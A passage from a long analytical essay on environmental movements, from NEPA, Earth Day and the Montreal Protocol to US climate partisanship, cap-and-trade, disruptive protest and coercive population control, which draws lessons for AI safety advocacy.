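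Much of the movement's organised growth came after the first laws. There were two full-time environmental lobbyists in 1969, 40 at the twelve leading organisations in 1975, and 88 in 1985, according to figures Muehlhauser takes from a 1991 study by Robert Mitchell and colleagues. In *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington*, Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues used more than 45,000 lobbying reports from the late 1990s to show that government activity and the number of lobby groups affect each other. The new environmental lobbyists may therefore have been as much a result of the laws as a cause of them.

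Membership figures have a similar problem. Between 1960 and 1985, the Sierra Club grew from 16,500 to 246,000 members, the National Audubon Society from 32,000 to 400,000, and the Wilderness Society from 10,000 to 52,000. Muehlhauser took these numbers from a 2005 book by Christopher Bosso. The Nation's *Environmentalism Turns 16* puts the Sierra Club at 377,000 near the end of this period, so the exact totals are uncertain. Some of these people joined in the early 1980s in anger at President Reagan's policies, so their membership can't have helped pass the laws of 1970.

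### Earth Day

Senator Gaylord Nelson, who held the hearings on the contraceptive pill, thought of Earth Day in the summer of 1969. Students were holding teach-ins against the Vietnam War, and Nelson wanted similar events about the environment. He hired Denis Hayes, a 25-year-old former student leader, whose small office sent out materials and let each community decide what to do. Established conservation groups did little to promote the day.

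On the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, Americans held more than 12,000 events with over 35,000 speakers, including about two-thirds of Congress, according to KCRW's *The History of Earth Day*. Earth Day had no build-up like the nine years of civil rights activism before the 1963 March on Washington, Rome points out in *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, a book extract published by Macmillan. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), later one of the movement's strongest legal groups, was a month old at the time.

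Most accounts say that 20 million people, about a tenth of the country, took part in the first Earth Day. Muehlhauser could not easily find an original source for this number. Irish America attributes it to the news agencies, and Nelson used it in a passage reprinted in EARTH Magazine's *The first Earth Day*, but neither explains how anyone counted. Sources also disagree about the size of the crowd on Fifth Avenue in New York, which Wilson Quarterly's *Big Agenda* (1987) puts at 100,000 and Sarah Pruitt, writing for History.com, puts at 250,000.

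The figure of 20 million also depends on what counts as taking part. Earth Day fell on a Wednesday, and about 10,000 schools and 2,000 colleges held events, so many of the 20 million were probably pupils who picked up litter or had a lesson on pollution. The figure is therefore not evidence that 20 million people chose to protest, though Muehlhauser notes that the day would still have been huge if the true number were a third as large.

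*Every Day is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2021) tested for lasting effects by comparing places where it rained on the first Earth Day in April 1970 with places where it stayed dry. Ten to twenty years later, people in the rainier places were less supportive of environmental spending, especially if they had been under 20 in 1970. The air in those places also contained more carbon monoxide. Rain on other days that April generally made no difference, which suggests that Earth Day itself mattered. The effects on attitudes and air were small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation for a typical difference in rainfall. The estimated effect on birth abnormalities was larger, which makes it harder to believe that one wet day caused it. The method also can't show whether Earth Day influenced federal law, because that law applied to wet and dry counties alike.

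### Rivals in Washington

President Nixon's aide John Ehrlichman saw the environment as a way to make Nixon more popular, according to the Harvard Gazette. Nixon set up the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in December 1970 by combining offices from several departments. That month he also signed the Clean Air Act, which required car makers to cut the main exhaust pollutants by 90% within about five years. Congress passed the Clean Water Act over his veto in 1972. It passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973, followed by laws on drinking water, toxic chemicals and hazardous waste. The EPA later estimated that air pollution controls had prevented about 200,000 early deaths in 1990 alone.

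Nixon expected to face Edmund Muskie, the Senate's leading Democrat on pollution, in the 1972 election. Early in 1970 Nixon proposed a fairly strong air pollution bill. A group working with the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader then accused Muskie of being soft on industry, and Muskie produced a stricter bill. The legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in 1985 that such competition can lead politicians to support a tougher law than any of them wanted.

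Environmentalists also tried to show that opposing them was risky. In the 1970 elections, Hayes and his colleagues targeted a "dirty dozen" of members of Congress. They spent about $50,000, and seven of the twelve lost, according to Good Morning America's *The real history of Earth Day and story behind the global eco-celebration*. One was George Fallon, who chaired the House committee in charge of roads. Both chambers had already passed versions of the Clean Air Act, the House in June with one vote against and the Senate in September with none. The defeats could therefore only have affected the final negotiations and later laws, although people sometimes credit the campaign with the act itself.

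### The clause almost nobody noticed

The movement had even less to do with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. The act requires federal agencies to study a major project's environmental effects before going ahead with it.

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, had seen federal agencies work against each other in Florida. The National Park Service was trying to protect the Everglades while the Army Corps of Engineers planned canals that might dry them out and the Transportation Department planned a huge airport beside them. According to Kershner's *NEPA, the National Environmental Policy Act*, one of Jackson's advisers recalled that when Jackson called the agencies' heads together, they hardly seemed to know that their plans conflicted.

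Jackson wanted expert help but had no money for it. He asked Russell Train, who ran the Conservation Foundation, to pay for Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist at Indiana University. Train agreed, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Addressing the Quiet Crisis*. Muehlhauser writes that the major environmental organisations seem to have played basically no role in developing or passing NEPA. They did hardly any lobbying, but the Conservation Foundation, a charity, paid Caldwell, who suggested the law's most important clause.

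Jackson's first bill mainly provided for research and a council to advise the president. At a hearing in April 1969, Caldwell said a statement of good intentions would not be enough and suggested making agencies evaluate the environmental effects of their own proposals. Two of Jackson's staff, William Van Ness and Daniel Dreyfus, drafted a requirement that officials make a "finding" about those effects. The Senate passed the bill in July without debate. Muskie then objected that agencies could not be trusted to police themselves. After bitter negotiations, he and Jackson agreed that agencies would have to publish a "detailed statement" of a project's effects and the alternatives to it, along with comments from other agencies.

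Newspapers focused on the new council, and the *New York Times* called Jackson the sponsor of a pollution bill. One congressional staffer later said that Congress would not have passed the Act if it had understood what the law would do.

HistoryLink's *The Birth of NEPA* explains that the courts enforced NEPA because the act created no agency to do so. In 1971 opponents of a nuclear power station at Calvert Cliffs, Maryland, sued the Atomic Energy Commission, which had told its licensing boards that they need not consider environmental effects unless somebody raised them. A federal appeals court ruled that the Commission had to weigh those effects itself, at every stage. Campaigners learned that they could ask a judge to stop a federal project if its environmental impact statement was missing or inadequate. By 1975 the Army Corps of Engineers said that NEPA had changed, delayed or halted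 350 of its projects.

Muehlhauser calls the early rulings a stroke of luck for environmentalists, but Dreyfus, who helped write the clause, and Ingram explain in *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1976) that the drafters wanted the threat of lawsuits to keep agencies honest. They did not foresee hundreds of cases, many of them about local matters. The movement had done little to pass NEPA, but Earth Day brought public pressure four months after it became law, and the Ford Foundation and other donors paid for environmental law firms that could use it. In these ways the movement did a great deal to make the Act powerful. This supports Open Philanthropy's bet on prepared groups, though many of the groups in this case organised only after the opportunity appeared.

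Dreyfus and Ingram already thought delay was perhaps the law's most dangerous side effect. One of the first statements, for a road in northern Alaska, was only eight pages. Within six years, agencies were commonly producing several volumes, and some groups were suing over projects they had failed to stop by other means. Jackson himself later complained about "affluent middle-class Americans" who blocked projects that would have given poorer people jobs.

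The delays later grew. In 2020 the council that NEPA created found that the full statements agencies completed between 2010 and 2018 had taken an average of four and a half years. Wind farms and power lines can need these statements, just as oil pipelines do. Congress set deadlines and page limits in 2023, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies. Defenders of NEPA reply that only about one federal decision in a hundred needs a full statement, and that agencies often cause delays because they have too few staff. Even so, opponents can use the law to hold up a useful project for years, even though it never requires an agency to choose the least harmful option.

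### Explaining the speed

Protest probably helped, though the evidence is weaker than campaigners sometimes suggest. The University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) reports that the sociologist Jon Agnone studied 406 environmental bills that Congress passed between 1960 and 1994. He found that public opinion had little effect unless protests drew politicians' attention to it. In a later paper, he estimated that each extra protest reported in the *New York Times* made environmental legislation 1.2% more likely. Climate Emergency Fund, which pays for protests, cites this estimate in its *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). People may also protest more when Congress is already considering a bill, which would make protest look more effective than it is.

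*Movement Organizations, Synergistic Tactics and Environmental Public Policy* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy, 2010) compared different kinds of movement activity from 1961 to 1990 and found that the growth of national organisations mattered most for getting Congress to pay attention and act. This gives some support to both the mass membership and the foundation money explanations. Bosso found that foundations gave essential early funding to nearly every environmental organisation that began in the 1960s and early 1970s. However, most of the largest groups came to rely on small donors, and large foundations paid for very few of the Earth Day events. Foundation money explains the lawsuits better than it explains the votes in Congress.

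Rising affluence helps explain why people cared. Americans who had moved to the suburbs for clean air and open space noticed when they lost them. But incomes had been rising for twenty years, so affluence can't explain why the laws came so suddenly. It does help explain why other rich countries acted at about the same time. Sweden set up an environmental protection agency in 1967, and Japan passed fourteen pollution laws in a single session of parliament in 1970. But people poisoned by industrial pollution had campaigned hard in Japan, so it is not a clear case of reform without a movement.

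Competition between politicians best explains the timing and strictness of the American laws. The parties had not yet divided over the environment. Democrats introduced nearly 80% of the environmental bills in Agnone's study, but a Republican president wanted credit for them too. Agnone also found that Congress passed most of these laws in election years, though this is weaker evidence than it seems because each two-year Congress ends in an election year and has to finish its work then. Politicians would have had little reason to compete if the public had not cared. Most plausibly, public concern grew through the 1960s, the disasters and Earth Day made it obvious, and ambitious politicians competed to respond.

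### The ozone layer

The American laws mostly dealt with harm that people could already see or smell. The campaign to protect the ozone layer is a closer parallel to technology risk, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had observed it.

Companies used gases called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* about where these gases went. CFCs hardly react with anything, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a loose oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules this way. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light that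 causes skin cancer and damages crops.

Americans began buying fewer spray cans before any national law restricted them. In 1975 the maker of Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. The next year the National Academy of Sciences broadly supported the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and the government banned them in most sprays in 1978. Pump sprays, roll-on deodorants and other propellants were already available, so the ban had little effect on most people. Canada and some Nordic countries took similar steps, but most of Europe did much less.

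Then interest faded. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, cut back its search for substitutes after Reagan's election made new rules less likely. Official estimates of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. Companies were using more CFCs in refrigeration, foam and electronics. In March 1985 about twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not require any cuts.

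Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by about 40% since the 1970s. No model had predicted so large a loss. The ozone hole was a trigger event, and some groups were prepared for it. The United Nations already had a convention to which countries could add a stronger agreement. The NRDC had sued the EPA in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs under the Clean Air Act.

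In September 1986 an alliance of American companies that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international limits. Its members expected American regulation anyway, and wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules. DuPont also said it could develop substitutes in about five years if it had a market for them, and limits on CFCs would create one. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont saw a chance to profit, since its CFCs earned little and it was well placed to sell their replacements. But DuPont had resisted regulation for more than a decade, and it did not promise to stop making CFCs until March 1988, after scientists found ozone loss over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The prospect of selling substitutes probably made it easier for DuPont to accept regulation, but did not make the company take the lead on it.

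The economics also favoured an agreement, because CFCs were cheaper to restrict than most technologies are. The EPA estimated that the benefits to the United States, mainly from preventing skin cancer deaths, would be more than a hundred times the costs. By its figures, cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country had joined in.

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, gave poorer countries ten extra years, and restricted trade with countries that did not join. The negotiators agreed to these terms before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. The research flights over Antarctica that firmly linked the hole to chlorine were still under way that month.

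The agreement also provided for regular reviews of the science, and governments tightened it as the evidence improved. In London in 1990, they agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. China and India, whose growing use of refrigerators could have undone the cuts, then joined. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the Protocol.

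Countries can also check whether others are complying, because CFCs show up in air samples. In 2018 scientists reported that someone was releasing a banned CFC again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Those emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

The Montreal Protocol's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The 2025 Antarctic hole was the fifth smallest since 1992 by American measurements, though its size varies a lot with the weather. In 2009 a team led by NASA scientists simulated a world in which countries had never restricted CFCs, and two-thirds of its ozone layer was gone by 2065.

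## Climate campaigning since the late 1980s

Climate campaigners hoped to do for carbon dioxide what the Montreal Protocol was doing for CFCs. But carbon dioxide comes mainly from burning coal, oil and gas, which supplied most of the world's energy, and no company could promise a replacement in five years. The US Senate had approved the Protocol unanimously in 1988. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that limited emissions from rich countries but not from poorer ones. While campaigners pressed for action on carbon dioxide, the environment became one of the most partisan subjects in American politics.

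In a 2024 report on this change, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI may develop, argued that the split had been avoidable. Heninger wanted people who work on AI safety to avoid a similar split.

### How the parties divided

In the late 1970s, Democrats were about ten percentage points more likely than Republicans to say in the General Social Survey, a long-running poll, that the government spent too little on the environment. By 1990 the gap had closed, and more than 70% of each party agreed. Republican support then fell steeply over twenty years, while Democratic support hardly changed. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* also cites Gallup polls in which the parties differed by 15 points in 1997, and by more than 50 in 2021, on whether global warming will seriously threaten people's way of life. When Pew asked in 2023 which of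 21 goals should be top priorities, the parties differed by 47 points on protecting the environment and 46 on climate change, about ten points more than on any other goal.

Heninger traces the split to particular decisions by climate scientists and environmentalists. According to *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, a summary of the argument, they sought Democratic allies in the 1980s and early 1990s and neglected Republicans who would still have listened. Their main ally was Al Gore, who had defended climate research in Congress against Reagan's cuts and became vice president in 1993.

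In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It was badly aimed as a climate policy because it also taxed nuclear and hydroelectric power, which emit very little carbon. Each exemption the administration granted encouraged other industries to ask for one, and Congress passed a small petrol tax instead. Voting for the BTU tax hurt some members in the 1994 election, when Republicans won the House for the first time in forty years, though gun control also hurt Democrats.

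The Kyoto Protocol followed in December 1997. Gore flew to Japan to rescue the talks, and the resulting treaty exempted developing countries, which the Senate had rejected five months earlier. Clinton signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it. Surveys before and after the administration's publicity campaign found no overall change in Americans' beliefs about the climate, but strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's policy and strong Republicans away from it.

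In 1989, fossil-fuel and manufacturing companies formed the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political donations. One conservative think tank began publishing doubts about climate science in 1991, but most others took no position until about 1996. Heninger thinks environmentalists could have won some of them over. Large environmental groups also took up causes such as women's rights and social justice. Heninger could not date most of these changes, so they may have followed the split instead of helping to cause it.

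Politicians divided before voters did. Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, used scores from the League of Conservation Voters, which rates members of Congress on their environmental votes. The gap between the parties' average scores grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010, far more than the gap in public opinion did. This fits Heninger's view that a fairly small number of people were decisive. But most of the change was among Republicans, over whom environmentalists had the least influence.

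### Was another path open?

Other countries provide the best evidence that the split was avoidable. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 rich economies whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change. In Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, the left and right did not differ significantly. The American gap was almost twice as large as the next largest. France and South Korea are about as divided as the United States on other matters, so general hostility between parties can't explain the American gap. AI Impacts found no correlation between overall partisanship and partisanship about the climate across the 14 countries with data on both.

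So concern about the climate doesn't have to follow party lines, but it is much harder to show that American campaigners could have prevented a partisan split. All seven places without a gap import more fossil fuel than they export. The United States, Canada and Australia are large producers, and all three have a gap. Sweden and Belgium also have one and produce hardly any, so fossil fuels are not the whole explanation. Still, the American movement faced opposition from a large domestic fossil fuel industry, and the French movement did not. Also, Pew's question was about personal habits, and a conservative who is willing to insulate the house might still vote against a carbon tax.

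Comparing the United States with its own past has a similar weakness. Republicans supported environmental protection in the 1980s, but nobody was yet close to making the oil industry sell less oil. Some of Heninger's foreign examples have since changed, too. Heninger cited the British Conservatives as a right-wing party that had stayed supportive, but in October 2025 their leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which nearly every MP had backed in 2008.

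One critic reviewed Heninger's report as if for an academic conference and said it should be rejected. The critic agreed that it documented the split well and found it somewhat convincing that Clinton and Gore were partly to blame. But Clinton and Gore were politicians, and the critic found little evidence about what the movement itself had done, or what would have happened if it had acted differently. Heninger seemed to assume that environmentalists could have produced a Republican equivalent of Al Gore. The critic suggested instead that environmentalists and fossil-fuel companies had irreconcilable interests and were each strong enough to capture a party. On this account, the fight began in the 1990s because politicians first proposed policies then that would cost the companies a lot of money.

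A former environmental lobbyist who worked in Washington from about 1990 to 2001 recalled working closely with conservative groups such as the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and said that together they had won some battles. By 2001, the lobbyist said, these alliances were failing because working with the other side had begun to threaten people's fundraising and access, and Republican organisers were punishing anyone who broke ranks. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that some environmentalists did seek allies on the right and lost them for reasons they didn't control.

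Heninger responded to such doubts by saying that other countries and earlier decades are not true counterfactuals but still help people judge what was possible. Heninger also thinks the companies and think tanks deserve more blame than the environmentalists, but focuses on the movement because activists can change only their own behaviour. AI safety groups likewise can't control whether Meta stops lobbying.

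A vote in September 2022 gives the critic's explanation some support. The Senate voted 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, to approve an amendment to the Montreal Protocol that cuts the use of HFCs, the powerful greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. The parties were further apart on the climate than ever, but American manufacturers made substitutes for HFCs and wanted the treaty. Better choices in the 1990s might have delayed the partisan split or made it smaller, but they probably could not have prevented a fight with companies that had no substitute to sell.

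### The climate bill of 2009–10

The most expensive attempt to get around that opposition was a bargain with business. Under a cap-and-trade system, the government limits total emissions and issues permits up to that limit. Companies can trade the permits, so the cuts happen wherever they cost least. A 1990 law, passed with support from both parties, had used this method to reduce acid rain at a lower cost than expected. In 2007, more than two dozen chief executives and the heads of several large environmental groups formed the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) to design a similar system for carbon.

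In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it, and 44 Democrats, many from states that relied on coal or oil, voted against. That summer, crowds from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, shouted at members of Congress in their home districts. The Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on passing a cap-and-trade bill in July 2010 without a final vote.

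Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, compared this failure with the health reform that Congress passed in March 2010, during the same recession and presidency. In her account, USCAP's environmental groups were in a weak position from the start. A company could bargain for generous terms inside the partnership and also belong to a trade association that lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had no such alternative, so they kept making concessions. They had assumed that business leaders would bring Republican votes, but by 2009 Republican politicians were more afraid of conservative activists and donors than of business leaders.

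The health reformers also bargained with industry, but some built an organisation outside Washington. Health Care for America Now spent $47 million linking unions and community groups in dozens of states behind an agreed list of demands. When the health bill nearly failed in January 2010, these groups dropped their favourite demand, a public insurance plan, and kept pressing Democrats to vote. Climate funders spent far more, much of it on television advertisements about "green jobs" that never explained the climate bill. In May 2009 only 24% of Americans told one pollster they understood what cap and trade meant. Opponents told families that cap and trade would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

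Eric Pooley, who had written a book about the campaign and then joined the Environmental Defense Fund, a USCAP member, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that USCAP was the main reason the bill had passed the House. He said campaigners had always wanted outside pressure too but had not managed to create it in time. He also blamed the recession, oil money and Obama's choice to put health care first. Also in Grist, the climate blogger Joe Romm blamed Obama and the Senate's rules. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, but the budget reconciliation procedure needs only a simple majority. Reid had considered using it for the climate bill in March 2009, but an executive from USCAP and the head of the Environmental Defense Fund talked him out of it.

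Skocpol answered in Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate* that more than two dozen Democrats had voted in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation, which would have let climate legislation pass by a simple majority. She said they didn't want such a vote because it would have forced them to take a side. If she was right, the supermajority requirement was partly a result of weak support in their home states, which is the problem she thought organisers should have worked on.

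The recession is the least convincing of these explanations, since health reform passed despite it, although a bill that raises energy prices is harder to sell in a slump than one that extends insurance. Skocpol's comparison is also flawed, because Democrats held 60 Senate seats for part of this period and could pass health reform without Republicans, while a climate bill was bound to lose some coal-state Democrats and needed Republicans to replace them. Outside pressure on Democrats would therefore have helped the climate bill less. Washington insiders also told Skocpol that outside groups had hardly mattered in the health campaign, so the effect of organising is uncertain even there. David Roberts, in Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, thought the climate bill would have passed with slightly better luck, and that everyone would then have praised USCAP's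 strategy.

### The law that passed in 2022

The Inflation Reduction Act was another test of these explanations. Democrats used reconciliation to pass it through the Senate in August 2022 by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie and every Republican opposed. It offered roughly $370 billion for clean energy and the climate, mostly in tax credits. Its only price on emissions was a fee on some methane leaks, so opponents could not easily attack it as an energy tax.

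Romm's explanation fits this case well, because the simple-majority route was decisive. The effect of outside pressure is less clear. Young activists in the Sunrise Movement occupied Nancy Pelosi's office in 2018 and probably helped make the climate a priority for Democratic candidates. But the final text came from private talks between Schumer, the Senate leader, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. Manchin had killed a larger bill, and he got new oil and gas leasing in return for supporting this one.

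Republicans then used the same procedure to undo much of it. Their tax and spending law of July 2025 also passed the Senate by 51 to 50. It ended the credits for electric cars that September and for home solar panels at the end of the year. New wind and solar farms had to start construction by July 2026, or be running by the end of 2027, to qualify for credits. Nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries kept their credits for longer. Companies had put most of the new clean-energy factories in Republican districts, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leaders in 2024 not to repeal all the credits. Only two House Republicans voted against the final bill.

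Skocpol had thought that big reforms are hard to undo. That was true of health reform, which survived a repeal attempt in 2017, when millions of people stood to lose their insurance. But the climate credits went mostly to companies and to people making a single large purchase, so fewer voters would notice losing them.

Skocpol proposed charging for carbon and sending most of the money back to every citizen in a yearly cheque. Canada introduced a similar scheme in 2019. Its budget watchdog found that most households got back more than they paid directly in carbon charges, but many Canadians did not know they received the money. The opposition campaigned to "axe the tax", and a new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, ended the consumer charge in April 2025. Visible benefits may still help, but people noticed the price at the pump more than the rebate.

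### Disruptive protest

After the failure in 2010, more climate activists turned to protest, and British groups went furthest in disrupting ordinary life. In November 2022 supporters of Just Stop Oil, which wanted an end to new oil and gas licences, climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on four days in a row.

Markus Ostarek, Brent Simpson, Cathy Rogers and James Özden studied how Just Stop Oil's protests affected views of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that took no part. The polling company YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 British adults before and after the protests. The share who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. The study, published in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024, is among the best real-world evidence for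 a positive radical flank effect.

The rise is small, though, and the study had no comparison group that missed the protests. The annual UN climate conference was meeting in Egypt in the same weeks. Someone who followed the news more closely than usual would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the climate in general, which could produce the same pattern. Experiments help with this problem. Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg had run two online experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about the climate, and found that one group's radical tactics made a moderate group more popular by contrast. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

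In other experiments, disruptive protest harmed the cause itself. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* describes three American experiments, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and opposition to Trump, in which blocking traffic or damaging property got attention but lowered support, although activists had expected such tactics to raise it. *The Cost of Climate Action* cites a 2020 experiment by Bugden in which marches increased support more than civil disobedience did among Democrats and independents who accepted that humans cause climate change. Neither increased support among Republicans, and civil disobedience slightly put off independents who doubted the science. These results don't contradict the M25 study, since a protest can make people dislike the protesters and still improve their opinion of a milder group.

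There is less evidence on lasting political effects. A study that followed 832 British people around the time of Extinction Rebellion's protests found that environmental concern rose nationally, but activism did not grow much. In 2025 Social Change Lab reported that two years of climate protests in Britain, Sweden and Germany were associated with a rise of 0.19 to 0.79 percentage points in the share of people intending to vote for greener parties. That could decide a close seat, but it is small enough that other events could have caused it.

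Social Change Lab has also estimated that Extinction Rebellion cut emissions about seven times as cheaply as Clean Air Task Force, a climate charity that effective altruists often recommend. The estimate depends on how much credit Extinction Rebellion gets for making Britain's climate targets stricter. Ministers had asked their official advisers about a net-zero target in October 2018, weeks before the group first blocked London's bridges. The protests may have made it easier to adopt the target in 2019, but nobody knows by how much, and a modestly lower estimate of their effect would eliminate Extinction Rebellion's advantage over Clean Air Task Force.

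Protest also hurt campaigners in ways that opinion surveys don't measure. Parliament gave the police new powers against disruptive protest in 2023, and in 2024 a judge sentenced five people who had planned the M25 action to four or five years in prison. Just Stop Oil ended its street campaign in 2025 and said it had won, because the government now opposed new licences. Labour had announced that policy in 2023, before it took office, and had its own reasons for it.

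### Claims, allies and members

Climate campaigners often worried about whether they sounded alarmed enough. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress he was 99% certain that the greenhouse effect was already warming the planet. Other climate scientists thought he had gone beyond the evidence, and a few rebuked him in public, but he turned out to be right. No body of research supported Roger Hallam's claim in 2019 that climate change would kill six billion people this century, and it let interviewers focus on the number instead of the risk. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* cites research showing that people don't lose trust in experts who give a range of figures. It also warns against presenting a policy as if it were a scientific finding, because people who dislike the policy may then doubt the science. Forecasts about AI are less certain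 than Hansen's claim was, so AI campaigners have more reason to state how unsure they are.

Pooley wrote in 2013 that no landmark environmental law had ever passed without votes from both parties. The Inflation Reduction Act later passed with votes from only one, and Congress repealed much of it within three years. The acid rain programme and the Montreal Protocol, which both parties supported, lasted for decades. A campaign that needs a single decision can perhaps succeed with one party's support, but limits on a dangerous technology would have to survive several changes of government.

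That makes the choice between insiders and a mass membership harder than Skocpol's comparison suggests. USCAP's insiders had access but no supporters who could put pressure on a wavering senator. Roberts thought a small, intense group of supporters moves politicians more than broad but weak approval in polls, and the Tea Party's success supports his view. But Skocpol wanted climate groups to build a large centre-left alliance with unions, churches and women's organisations, and such partners expect help with their own causes. AI Impacts advises movements to avoid taking positions on unrelated subjects, because each one drives away people who agree with the main goal. A movement that wants both members and Republican votes would have to recruit people who disagree about most other things and keep its demands narrow enough to hold them together, which American climate groups have rarely managed.

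## Harm done by well-meant campaigns: population control and nuclear power

The people who campaigned to slow world population growth and those who opposed nuclear power both believed they were preventing a catastrophe. American climate campaigners got much less than they asked for, but the population campaign had more success. Rich governments and foundations paid for it, and its ideas influenced policy in India and China, where more than a third of humanity then lived. Millions of people had operations they did not want. Opponents of nuclear power won completely in one large country, Germany, and economists have since estimated how many people died as a result.

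### A forecast of famine

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who had studied butterflies, published *The Population Bomb* in 1968. The book opened by claiming that "The battle to feed all of humanity is over" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, as quoted in Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism*. The book sold three million copies, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than two dozen times, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t*.

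The fear had some basis. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, faster than ever before, and two droughts in a row had left India dependent on American wheat. But Indian farmers adopted new high-yielding varieties, and their wheat harvest roughly doubled between 1965 and 1972. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere killed far fewer people in the 1970s than Ehrlich had forecast, and the world's death rate fell. Ehrlich later wrote to the *New York Times* that at least 200 million people had starved since 1968. Even if that is right, they died of chronic hunger over more than three decades, not in the sudden mass famines he had predicted.

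Ehrlich's certainty did more damage than his error, because it changed which policies seemed humane. If hundreds of millions of people were going to die anyway, it could seem kind to stop sending food to countries judged beyond saving, and Ehrlich endorsed a proposal to do that. He also thought the United States should have used what he called "coercion in a good cause" by pressing India to sterilise every man with three or more children and sending helicopters and surgical instruments to help, as Demsas (2026) recounts in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*.

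### India's Emergency

Ehrlich joined a movement that already had powerful backers. John D. Rockefeller III had founded the Population Council in 1952 to support research on population and contraception, and the Ford Foundation paid for similar work and advised the Indian government. In 1965 President Johnson told the United Nations that five dollars spent on population control was worth a hundred spent on economic growth. American aid for population programmes rose from about $2 million that year to more than $120 million in 1972.

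India began its own programme in 1952, and some states were paying men to have vasectomies by the late 1950s. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, made sterilisation one of his main causes. State governments set quotas and passed them down to junior officials. Teachers could lose their pay if they did not bring in enough people to be sterilised, and some families could not get ration cards until someone had the operation.

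Doctors in India sterilised about 1.3 million people in the year before the Emergency, 2.7 million in the next year, and more than 8 million in the year to March 1977. Most were men, and many were poor. An official inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and more than 500 complaints that doctors had sterilised unmarried people. In November 1976 Robert McNamara, the president of the World Bank, visited India and praised its leaders' determination.

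Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost badly, especially in the northern states where the drive had been harshest. Sterilisations fell below one million the next year. The drive left many Indians distrustful of any kind of family planning, which made it harder to offer contraception to people who wanted it.

### Missile science and the one-child policy

China introduced its one-child policy in 1979 and 1980. In *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy*, the anthropologist Greenhalgh (2003) traces the policy's core ideas to Western science, although outsiders often assumed that it came from communist ideology. Greenhalgh's account centers on Song Jian, a missile scientist trained in cybernetics, the study of how to control complex systems. Song was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao's trusted science adviser (*Of Population Projections and Projectiles*, UC Irvine,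 2010).

On a trip to Europe in 1978, Song learned about work inspired by the Club of Rome, whose 1972 report *The Limits to Growth* had used a computer model to argue that the planet could not sustain continued growth. He adapted the method to China. His group projected that the population would pass four billion by 2080 if women kept having three children each. They also calculated that China could comfortably support only about 700 million people, and concluded that the fastest acceptable way to reach that number was for nearly every couple to stop at one child.

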